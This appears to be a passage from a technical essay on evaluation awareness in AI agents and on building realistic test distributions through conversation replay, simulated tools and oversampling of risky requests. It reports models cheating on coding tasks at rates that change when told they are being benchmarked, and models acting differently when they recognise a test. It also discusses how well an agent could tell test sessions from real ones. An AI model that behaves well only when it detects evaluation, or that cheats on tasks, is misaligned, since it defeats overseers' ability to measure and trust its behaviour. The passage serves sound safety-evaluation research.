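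The effect on behaviour can be in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative. The experiment added one line to a coding task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Only the added line differed, so it must have caused the drop, at least in that environment.

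Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite bias, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether an agent respects warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

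Success seems to have depended more on what the models thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the true purpose, but in 22.8% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning right. Test and real cases were only approximately matched, so some of the gap may have other causes. Still, a tester can't assume that awareness makes a model look safer, and so can't treat a bad result as a lower limit on the true risk.

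Developers often report how common evaluation awareness is but not how it affects behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

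A KL limit helps here only if P resembles deployment. If P matched deployment exactly, the detection-error calculation would apply to the agent as to any other observer, and at τ = 0.2 the agent could tell a tilted session from an ordinary one at most 70% of the time. Staying close to P does not help if the agent already recognises every scenario in P as a test.

### Replaying real conversations

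One way to get a P that resembles deployment is to build it from real deployment conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.

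They also asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations, so by this measure the two were indistinguishable. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests as evaluations. This was a favourable case for replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, which model wrote the assistant's replies explained 11% of the variation in how test-like real transcripts seemed, and rewriting the last few messages didn't remove the effect. A model is therefore likely to label more replayed conversations as evaluations when the logs come from another company.

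The replays gave useful forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories. They did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and were closer in eight of them. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

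Replayed conversations contain the old model's replies, which the new model might never have written. This was a smaller problem than differences between the test software and the production environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The environment is the hard part of testing agents, since an unreleased assistant can't be run on a live mailbox. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A second model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to say which was real. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% is chance, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and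 read-only access to network services. To test an office assistant this way, the simulator would need the equivalent, a snapshot of the mailbox on the day of the request.

Outside testers rarely have such logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat is good enough for a rough P for chat, but they didn't validate any public substitute for agents that use tools.

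Plain replay is an average-case test, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which is what tilting and importance weights do. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million logged requests, and only among the 1% that involve something irreversible, such as a bulk deletion. Raising the share of those requests to 50% makes the failure 50 times as common, or one in 200,000, with a divergence from the logs of 1.6 nats. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the tester counts each failure as a fiftieth of one. The tester can do all this before running the agent, by sorting the logs. This method won't help with a tool that the assistant has only just acquired, because no logged request will have used it.
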